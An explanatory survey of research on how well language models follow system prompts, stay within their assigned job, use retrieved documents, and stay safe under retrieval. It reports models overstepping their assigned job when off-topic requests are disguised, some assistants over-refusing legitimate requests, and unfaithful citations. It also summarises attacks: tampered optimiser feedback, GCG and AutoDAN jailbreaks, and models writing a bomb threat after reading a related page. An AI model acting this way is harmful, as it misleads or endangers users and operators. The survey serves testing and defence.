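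Kutomanov tried to measure how many rules a model can handle by giving it meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when it had to replace every word in the text. The test used one old model on an artificial task, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers for a customer service prompt. It does show that the number of rules a model can handle depends on how often they apply.

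Models failed considerably more often when Mu and colleagues added lists of forbidden words to their test prompts. This may be partly because the list puts the words into the model's context. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that in just over a quarter of failures, naming the forbidden word had made the model more likely to produce it. The paper suggests naming a category instead, such as "do not mention any cities" rather than "do not say Paris".

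### Long conversations

A model can stop following a rule that is still in its context window. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), 12 models investigated a fictional software failure. Early in the conversation, each model read a policy file listing three things to do in every answer, such as including an incident number, and five things never to do, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the failure.

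Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models obey prohibitions less often as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements, and warns that an operator who only checks for required text, such as an incident number, could miss the violations.

Most of the other prohibitions held up well. Mistral Large 3 almost never used the word "however" or wrote in the first person, even at turn 25, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 runs. Qwen 3.5 failed one requirement from the start, ending its answers with the required audit tag in fewer than half of its runs at every conversation length. The rules were all about formatting and came from a file instead of the system prompt, so it is unknown how quickly a system prompt rule like "never reveal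 a customer's record" would fade.

Gamage's preferred explanation is that the policy gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Alternatively, the model may imitate its own earlier answers. Each answer with an incident number gives it an example of including one. But an answer without bullet points doesn't clearly show that they should be avoided, and one slip gives the model a bulleted list to copy. Consistent with this second explanation, Mu and colleagues found that examples of an unrelated task distracted models more when they were spread over several turns than when they all came in one message.

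Other studies also found that compliance declines, but not that it declines most for prohibitions. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test with 50-turn conversations, in which compliance fell by more than 11% for a single rule and by more than 38% for several rules at once. In another 2026 study, Mittal gave models a second task to do while following rules about their answers. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell by as much as 50%.

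The number of turns may matter less than the amount of text. In a second set of runs, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools that the task did not need. With these descriptions in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the bullet-point rule at turn 5 in 50% of runs instead of 73%, and Qwen 3.5 in 10% instead of 60%. The longest conversations had about 35,000 tokens, far below the context limit of most current models.

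### Requests outside the assistant's job

Most operators want their assistant to stick to its job. A pharmacy, for example, doesn't want to pay for its assistant to do customers' maths homework, and it especially doesn't want the assistant to give legal advice. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 21 such assistants, each with a list of what the assistant may and may not do, a standard refusal and some examples. They tested the assistants on questions within their job and on 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside it.

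A model also rewrote each off-topic question to make it seem relevant to the assistant's task. For example, an assistant that books medical appointments refused to convert a mixed number into a fraction, but did so when the request was presented as part of a compliance audit.

Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B failed to refuse an average of 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives 70.72% for the disguised questions, but its detailed results show that this is the increase over the plain ones.)

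The model that was best at refusing disguised questions in the main comparison, Mistral 24B, refused 76% of them, but it also turned away 27% of the legitimate requests. Qwen-3 235B turned away only 1% of legitimate requests and refused 29% of the disguised questions. The paper combines the two abilities in a single score, the harmonic mean of the share of legitimate requests accepted and the share of outside questions refused:

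score = 2 × accepted × refused / (accepted + refused)

Mistral 24B scores 80% and Qwen-3 235B scores 78%, but they make very different errors. The pharmacy would probably prefer Qwen's, because answering an off-topic question about fractions does less harm than refusing a question about medicine. Lei and colleagues object that an assistant that answers a forbidden question, even a harmless one, has failed to stay within its limits and may be unreliable in serious cases too. This is plausible, but they did not test whether models that answer off-topic questions also break more important rules.

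### When the prompt itself is wrong

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the system prompt without authorisation so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, not the model itself. The update had brought back old instructions and was active for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible. They included instructions not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to prioritize matching the earlier posts in a thread,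 including hateful ones, over responding responsibly.

Both accounts come from the company responsible, and outsiders can't fully check them. If they are right, Grok followed its instructions in both cases, so training it to follow the system prompt more closely would not have helped and might have made things worse. The July instructions are harder to recognize as a problem than the May one, because a request to match the user's tone would look harmless in most prompts.

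System prompts written by software can also be bad. In automatic prompt optimisation, a model proposes a system prompt, a program scores the resulting answers, and the model uses this feedback to revise the prompt. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, EACL 2026) found that someone who can tamper with the feedback can steer the optimiser towards prompts that make the application answer harmful requests. Tampering raised the attack success rate by up to 48 percentage points and was much more effective than planting bad requests among the test questions.

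### What a developer can do

When users' instructions conflict with the system prompt, the choice of model makes a large difference, as the gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3 235B shows. An operator who can't switch models can word the rule more firmly. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Qwen 3 235B improved most among the models they report in detail, from 33.1% to 70.6%.

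When the prompt also prescribed the exact words of the refusal, the average score fell to 85.0%. The model then had to give the scripted refusal as well as keep the rule, so the lower score doesn't prove that it broke the rule more often. Still, there is little reason to script the wording unless it matters legally. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that stricter wording can also make a model refuse more legitimate requests.

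Another simple remedy is to repeat the rule after the user's message. Guo and colleagues found that this made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly worse at other tasks. After they trained the model, this and similar additions improved robustness less and harmed performance on other tasks more, and some made the model worse at both. Operators should therefore repeat their tests when they change models, and be prepared to delete instructions that the old model needed.

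Better evidence supports repeating rules that the model forgets. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, users gave requirements at different points in a conversation of up to 20 turns. Restating them all at the end raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions about every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3, but reports no test of this. The harness can restate the rules automatically. It can also leave out tools that the current task doesn't need, and start a new conversation when the customer changes the subject.

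Developers can fix a prompt with too many rules by removing some of them. A program can check an answer's length or format more reliably than a model can follow a rule about it, and the harness can leave out the refund rules until a customer asks for a refund. Studies of how the number of rules affects models suggest that this should help, but they used artificial lists and did not test shorter versions of real prompts.

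Lei and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt meant to keep an assistant to its job. One instructs the model to return to its system prompt before it responds, and the other instructs it to focus on what the user is really asking. The first improved refusal of requests outside the assistant's job by 41% for Llama-3.3 70B and 27% for Qwen-3 30B, and the second improved it by up to 23%. These are large gains from a few words, but without either addition Llama-3.3 70B refused only 4% of the disguised off-topic questions, so it would still miss many.

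Operators should guard against faulty prompts as they would against faulty code, by reviewing and testing every change. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. The July failure came less than two months later. Checking who changes a prompt doesn't show what the new prompt will do, so the operator should also run every version, including any written by an optimiser, through a fixed set of test conversations before release. For tampered feedback, Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that clearly marks the untrusted text. In one kind of attack, it cut the increase in the success rate from 23 percentage points to 7.

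## Does retrieval from vetted documents make answers more reliable?

The pharmacy's system prompt tells the assistant to answer only from the leaflets. That instruction can't help if the relevant passage isn't in the context window, and the chain has far too many leaflets to send with every question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds the few passages relevant to each question.

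### From leaflet to answer

Before any customer writes in, software splits each leaflet into passages, often a few paragraphs long. A bad split can change the meaning of a passage. If the heading "Children under 12" ends up in one passage and the dose in the next, the second passage looks like advice for everyone.

An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The harness stores each vector with its passage in a database.

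When a customer asks a question, the embedding model converts it into a vector too. The harness compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, with (3, 4) for a question about stomach pain, (4, 3) for a passage on side effects and (5, 0) for one on storage. The side-effects passage would score 24/25, or 0.96, and the storage passage 15/25, or 0.6.

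In top-k selection, the harness keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k is a number the developer chooses. Many systems then rerank these passages with a second model, which reads the question together with each passage and puts the most useful ones first. Reranking is more accurate than comparing vectors but too slow to run on the whole corpus.

Finally, the harness adds the best passages to the model's input, each with a label. The instructions tell the model to give a passage's label after each statement that relies on it, and to say so if the leaflets don't answer the question. The model may not follow either instruction. The harness itself can also decline to answer when the best passage scores below a threshold, but a high score only means that a passage is on the right topic.

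Operators hope that retrieval will give them up-to-date facts, sources that a reader can check, and answers confined to approved text. The hope for up-to-date facts is reasonable, because the pharmacy can replace a leaflet in minutes, while a model's memory stops at its training data. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. But achieving one of these benefits doesn't guarantee the others. An answer can be up to date but cite the wrong leaflet, or cite the right leaflet but add a claim from the model's memory.

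### The test of legal research tools

The best-known test of whether retrieval makes answers more reliable used legal research tools. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell tools that search their databases of legal documents and write an answer with citations. Both companies had advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucinations, meaning false or made-up statements. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these tools and to GPT-4 without any documents (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024).

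The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had only the written criteria, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

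They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but didn't cite sources for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
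| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore probably helped, though much less than the advertising suggested. The comparison may even overstate the benefit, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages answers like "I don't know."

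Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it seldom gave a full answer, which the last column of the table doesn't show. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Questions about changing law directly test whether retrieval delivers current facts. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on the questions about time and jurisdiction than on the others. Lexis+ AI corrected an outdated assumption about a time limit in one of the researchers' trick questions and cited the amended statute. In another answer, it described a rule from a California case as good law and cited the very decision that had overruled it.

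Both companies objected. The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes. Stanford replied that Thomson Reuters had refused several requests for access to the right tool (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). The company then provided access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, responded that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it, and that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

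Dahn may be right about the questions. Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard ones and weren't trying to estimate the error rate in everyday use. But Thomson Reuters's figure comes from its own tests. Dahn's reply describes how lawyers graded the answers, but it doesn't give the questions or the results for each type.

LexisNexis said that its own data pointed to a much lower hallucination rate, and that a new version released in late April 2024 fixed many of the problems. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it also wrote that its promise was "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations, meaning that each link leads to a real document. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

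### Newer tests in law and medicine

These tools have changed since 2024, so LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a comparison of three other legal tools, ChatGPT and human lawyers on 200 questions about US law. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of one another. Xira puts their accuracy at 79% to 81% and the lawyers' at 71%. The comparison tested whole products, so it doesn't show how much retrieval contributed to their scores.

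In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four models with two search methods and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (in English) and a national civil code (in French). One search method, E5, compares embeddings, while the much older BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the question. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%.

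GPT-5 was the newest model in the test. With BM25, 20.1% of its answers on data protection and 8.3% of its answers on civil law contained such a claim. With E5, the shares rose to 36.2% and 22.0%. For the small model Llama-3-8B, E5 was worse on data protection but better on civil law. A developer therefore can't choose a search method on its general reputation, and has to test it with the model and the documents that the application will use. (The study also gives rates for contradicted claims alone. Some are higher than the rates for both kinds together, so the two measures are hard to reconcile.)

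Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. On data protection, GPT-5 with BM25 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were faulty, but one answer in five contained at least one faulty claim. Of the three legal tools in the 2024 test, Westlaw's hallucinated most and wrote the longest answers. A pharmacy assistant that answers the question in two sentences has fewer chances to be wrong than one that adds a page of background.

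Das and colleagues also found that questions worded like a legal expert's generally led to fewer hallucinations than questions worded like a citizen's or civil officer's. The pharmacy's customers aren't pharmacists, so testing the assistant with questions written by staff may make it look more reliable than it is.

All of these systems used retrieval, so the study can't show whether it helped. Kim and colleagues tested this in medicine by giving 200 questions to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval. Half were real questions from patients, and half were modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The search covered medical papers, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and supplied 16 passages per question. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 separate judgements of the passages and answers.

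Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of factually correct answers fell by up to 6% for GPT-4o, and the completeness of Llama-3.1's statements fell by more than 5%. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and all 16 together contained just a third of the facts a good answer needed. The models also used the passages poorly. Only 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it did not use about half of the relevant passages.

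Both models are old, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct. The result also may not carry over to the pharmacy. Models' training data includes a great deal about common medical questions, so a poor search adds little to their answers and can easily introduce errors. The training data includes nothing about the chain's own return policy. Still, retrieval can make answers less reliable. Kim and colleagues tried two simple remedies, which were to rewrite the question before searching and to remove irrelevant passages before passing the rest to the model. Together, these raised Llama-3.1's score on one set of medical exam questions by 12% and GPT-4o's by 3.4%.

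### Passages that do not settle the question

A retrieved passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example about the "Page Not Found" error, whose code, 404, is supposedly named after a room in a famous laboratory. The question is which laboratory. A passage that explains what the error means and why it occurs is relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

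*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so an application can use it on live questions. Given the definition and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

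Joren and colleagues then looked at what models do when the context doesn't contain enough information to answer a question, in which case they should ideally decline. Retrieval improved overall performance but made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the passages often contained the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the passages didn't contain enough information. Gemma, a smaller model, was wrong on 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context, though the second group may contain harder questions. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the topic makes a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer.

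Joren and colleagues advise against declining every question for which the context is insufficient, because large models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often from memory. They instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict which answers would be wrong, and declined those. Among the questions that the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. Declining whenever the context is insufficient makes more sense for the pharmacy than for a general quiz, because an answer from memory breaks the rule to answer only from the leaflets, even when it is right.

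These models were from 2024. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) ran a related test on current models, though mostly on the small, cheap ones in each family and with little reasoning allowed. Each of 5,314 questions showed an excerpt from a court opinion that cites a case, and asked which of five statements was the legal rule the case stood for. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a statement in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, the oldest) of these questions.

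Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong statement in only 30% of the impossible questions. But it also declined 26% of the questions that did have a correct option, while none of the ordinary models declined more than 8%. The test shows that newer models still guess when the evidence is missing, although it involved no search, and models may guess more often when choosing from a list than when answering an open question.

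### What declining is worth

Suppose customers ask the pharmacy's assistant 1,000 questions about medicines (the numbers are invented). For 800 of them, the search finds passages that contain the answer, and the assistant gets 40 (5%) wrong. For the other 200, the passages don't contain the answer. The assistant answers 120 of these (60%) wrongly and declines the other 80. In total it gives 160 wrong answers, an error rate of 16%, and three quarters of them come from questions where the passages lacked the answer.

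The pharmacy could try to halve any of three problems: misreading good passages, failing to find them, or guessing without them.

| Version | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 760 | 80 |
| Misreads good passages half as often | 140 | 780 | 80 |
| Search fails half as often | 105 | 855 | 40 |
| Guesses half as often | 100 | 760 | 140 |
| Search fails and model guesses half as often | 75 | 855 | 70 |

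A more capable model would most obviously help by reading the passages better, but better reading removes only 20 errors. Better search removes 55 and guessing less often removes 60, so the assistant's willingness to decline to answer matters about as much as whether the search works. Better search is preferable where possible, because it also gives 95 more customers a right answer. But no search can find what isn't in the leaflets. If a customer asks about a herbal remedy that none of them mentions, the only good response is to say so and offer to put the customer in touch with a pharmacist.

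Demir's results suggest that the table is optimistic in assuming that the assistant can guess less without declining questions it could have answered. If the assistant behaved as Jev did, it would give only about 60 wrong answers to the 200 questions without evidence, but it would also decline about 210 of the other 800. It would avoid about 70 errors overall, since it would have got some of those 210 wrong. With these numbers, the change is worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least three times as bad as an unnecessary referral to a pharmacist. That is surely the case for a question about the maximum dose, but surely not when a customer is merely curious whether a tablet's filler is lactose-free. The harness can use a stricter threshold for some topics than for others.

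An application can also check one model's answer against another's. Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, and sent the other answers to a person. The number of wrong citations fell by half.

### Does the cited passage support the sentence?

A citation makes an answer easier to check, but it also makes people more inclined to believe the answer without checking. Magesh and colleagues consider a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support more dangerous than an invented source. A lawyer can spot an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to find out whether it supports the claim. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held.

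Such errors reach the courts. Demir cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which involve a real authority cited for a proposition it doesn't support. The list isn't limited to tools with retrieval, but Demir also mentions a federal court's October 2026 review of filings that relied on an AI tool in Westlaw. The person who wrote the filings admitted not checking the tool's claims.

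Measurements of citation quality outside law vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two benchmarks for agents that search the web and write long reports. In the first, from 2025, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In the second, from 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower figure doesn't mean citations have got worse.

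A citation can support a sentence and still mislead readers about where the sentence came from. A model that already knows an answer can write it down and then cite a passage that fits. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes such a citation as correct but unfaithful, a distinction it takes from Wallat and colleagues. A high score for correct citations therefore doesn't prove that the model answers from the documents. Answering from memory does no harm while the model's memory agrees with the documents, but if a document changes, the model may go on giving the old answer.

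The harness can require a short quotation with each citation and check that the words occur in the cited passage. This catches invented sources and quotations, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a genuine quotation. To catch that, the operator needs a guard or a person to compare each sentence with its source.

### What vetting cannot fix

The pharmacists approve every leaflet before it enters the corpus. This keeps out nonsense and makes it harder for an outsider to plant a document, but a leaflet that was correct when they approved it can later become outdated.

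An outdated document can pass both a sufficiency check and a citation check. In the United States, food labels have had to declare nine major allergens since 2023, when sesame was added to the list. A leaflet that an expert approved in 2022 would correctly have said eight. If the assistant retrieves that leaflet today, the context is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which deliberately allows for passages that contain a wrong answer. The citation would also be accurate, because the leaflet does say eight.

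The harness needs information that isn't in the text, such as the date of each leaflet and whether a newer version has replaced it, and should leave withdrawn versions out of the search. Hiding them later can make things worse. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeatedly state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and then suppressed citations to cases flagged as bad law, which would have left the error in place while removing the citation that could have alerted the reader to it.

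Approved documents can also contradict each other. When asked about retaliation claims under US family leave law, Lexis+ AI generated an answer that described the courts as divided and cited cases on both sides. One was a recent decision that settled the matter for the region in question, and the others were older decisions by lower courts. A similarity score doesn't capture this difference in authority because it only measures how similar texts are. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim depends on its date, jurisdiction and status as well as its words.

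The pharmacy has the same problem on a smaller scale if the manufacturer's leaflet and the chain's advice sheet give different maximum doses. The developer can rank the kinds of document in advance and have the harness apply that ranking before passing the passages to the model. Without such a ranking, the assistant should decline to answer or report that the sources differ. Joren and colleagues classify contradictory context as insufficient unless it also shows which answer applies.

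Retrieval supplements what a model learned in training but doesn't erase it. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may have seen far more text in training about a general rule than about an exception to it, and may follow the rule even when the exception applies. They tested Ask Practical Law AI by asking when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. It described the standard as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The three articles it cited all discuss the reversal of the earlier decisions, and one mentions the reversal in its title. The model may have relied on decades of older text from its training, or it may have misread the articles. The researchers couldn't see which parts of the articles the tool had passed to the model.

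The pharmacy can test whether its assistant answers from the leaflets or from memory. In a test copy of the corpus, a developer changes the maximum dose in one leaflet to a number that appears nowhere else, then asks the assistant for that dose. If the assistant gives the real figure, it is answering from memory, even if it cites the leaflet. An assistant that always gives the changed figure is following its instructions, but it would also repeat a misprint. For doses, the harness could therefore ask a second model that has no access to the documents for the usual maximum, and send the question to a pharmacist when the two answers differ.

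## Why can retrieval make a safe model give unsafe answers?

The pharmacy also wants its assistant to refuse dangerous requests, such as a question about lethal doses. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested eleven models and found that retrieval made most of them less safe. An assistant that answers only from the pharmacy's leaflets could therefore be less safe than the same model without them, even though pharmacists have approved every leaflet.

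### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues asked each model 5,592 harmful questions from public test sets, covering 16 kinds of risk, including malware, disinformation and unlicensed legal advice. The corpus was English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million paragraphs. For each question, they retrieved five paragraphs with BM25, a word-matching search method, and instructed the model to use only those. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe.

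The right-hand column of this table combines the separate rates that the paper gives for safe and unsafe documents, so its figures are approximate.

| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval | Unsafe answers with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9% |
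| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 13% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 39% |

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories on its own and in all 16 with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed safest. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without safety alignment, was already largely unsafe without retrieval. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the retrieved paragraphs made almost no difference.

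All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier. The definition of "unsafe" is also broad. Some questions ask for legal or financial advice, which a law firm might want its own tool to give. But the increase for Llama-3-8B occurs in every category, so these questions can't explain all of it.

### Safe documents, unsafe answers

An and colleagues checked whether the harmful information came from Wikipedia. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if two models agreed that at least one paragraph was unsafe. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, mostly because of articles about famous malware.

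Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of questions when the retrieved paragraphs were unsafe and 7.9% when they were safe. Only 5.3% of questions had unsafe paragraphs, so these contributed about 1.7 percentage points (0.053 × 31.5) to the overall rate of 9.2%. Questions with safe paragraphs contributed the other 7.5 points. Replacing all the unsafe paragraphs with safe ones would therefore lower the rate only to 7.9%, still more than 20 times the rate without retrieval.

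The researchers read a sample of these cases and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used a document about how police track vehicles with GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, the model added harmful details it had learned in training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to RAG prompts. Models mostly learn refusal from bare questions, whereas a RAG prompt asks them to summarise sources. Once a model has started on the summary, it may draw on everything it knows to make the answer complete. The researchers didn't look inside the models to test this, but they found that a single paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour, and that more paragraphs made unsafe answers more likely.

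The model's own safety still matters a great deal, since the models that were safest without retrieval were mostly also the safest with it. Gemma-7B was an apparent exception, probably because it was bad at using documents. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, it answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, while the other models answered 64% to 78% correctly and declined fewer than 5%. An operator who replaced Gemma with a more capable model could therefore get more unsafe answers.

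The researchers also gave the models random paragraphs as documents. A model that used only these documents should get every question wrong. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, so it was using its memory. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, yet it also drew on its memory when it gave harmful answers. How well a model follows the instruction to "use only the documents" on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of whether it will follow it on dangerous ones.

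### Why old attacks failed on the new setup

Developers often red-team their own systems, meaning they attack them to find weaknesses. An and colleagues tried two automatic red-teaming methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which add text to a harmful question and adjust that text until the model complies. Most of the attacks that worked on Llama-3-8B alone failed when the prompt also contained retrieved paragraphs.

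Preparing the attacks with paragraphs in the prompt made them more effective, but they still worked less well in the test than during preparation. The text an attack adds becomes part of the search query, so it changes which paragraphs the search returns, and the resulting prompt differs from the one used to prepare the attack.

This hinders attackers, but it can also mislead the operator. If the pharmacy tries a public collection of jailbreaks on its assistant and nearly all of them fail, it may conclude that the assistant is safe, even though plain harmful questions with no jailbreak text may get unsafe answers more often than they did from the model alone.

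### Wikipedia, the open web and biased answers

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models from 2024 and early 2025 without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with open web search. An earlier workshop version, *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (2025), reported that wider web access was associated with fewer refusals and more bias.

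The detailed results suggest that having any retrieval matters much more than how broad the sources are. On one set of harmful requests, the five models refused an average of 84% without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with either of two web agents. Qwen2.5-3B refused more often with the web than with Wikipedia. On questions that invite stereotypes, Llama 3.2 with retrieval refused less often (45% to 50%) than a version without retrieval whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed (74%).

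These agents also had instructions to search, fetch and summarise. Yu and colleagues point out that such instructions may push a model to finish the task rather than consider whether it should. Part of the drop in refusals may therefore come from the instructions rather than the documents.

Retrieval also made answers more stereotyped. On a scale from 1 (most stereotyped) to 5, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 4.28 without retrieval to 3.54 when it retrieved from Wikipedia, and to between 3.13 and 3.37 when it retrieved from the web. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cleaning the documents prevents this by comparing uncensored, partly censored and fully censored collections, and found biased outputs even with the fully censored one. Vetting the leaflets therefore doesn't guarantee fair answers. The pharmacy can check for bias by sending the same question about pain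 relief from customers who mention different ages, sexes or nationalities, and comparing the replies.

### Is it the answer in the document or just the topic?

Later experiments with irrelevant documents contradict Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests along with web pages that ranged from warnings against the act to material that helps with it. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

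| Page the model fetched | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| On the topic, arguing against the act | 2.25 |
| On the topic, directly helpful for the act | 2.91 |

Reading a page of warnings made models give unsafe answers, but reading an unrelated page did not. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuation. The harmful details in such responses were often absent from the page. When the researchers masked the topic-specific words, the model refused again. They think a page on the topic brings out harmful knowledge the model already has.

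Warning pages had a much smaller effect on some commercial models. They raised the average score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, more strictly separated the effect of a document's topic from the effect of the answer in it. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with an article that contained at least part of the answer, with articles on the same topic without the answer, and with random articles. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when they had the article with the answer. Articles on the same topic without the answer clearly raised the rate for Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly raised it for Phi-4. The other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents.

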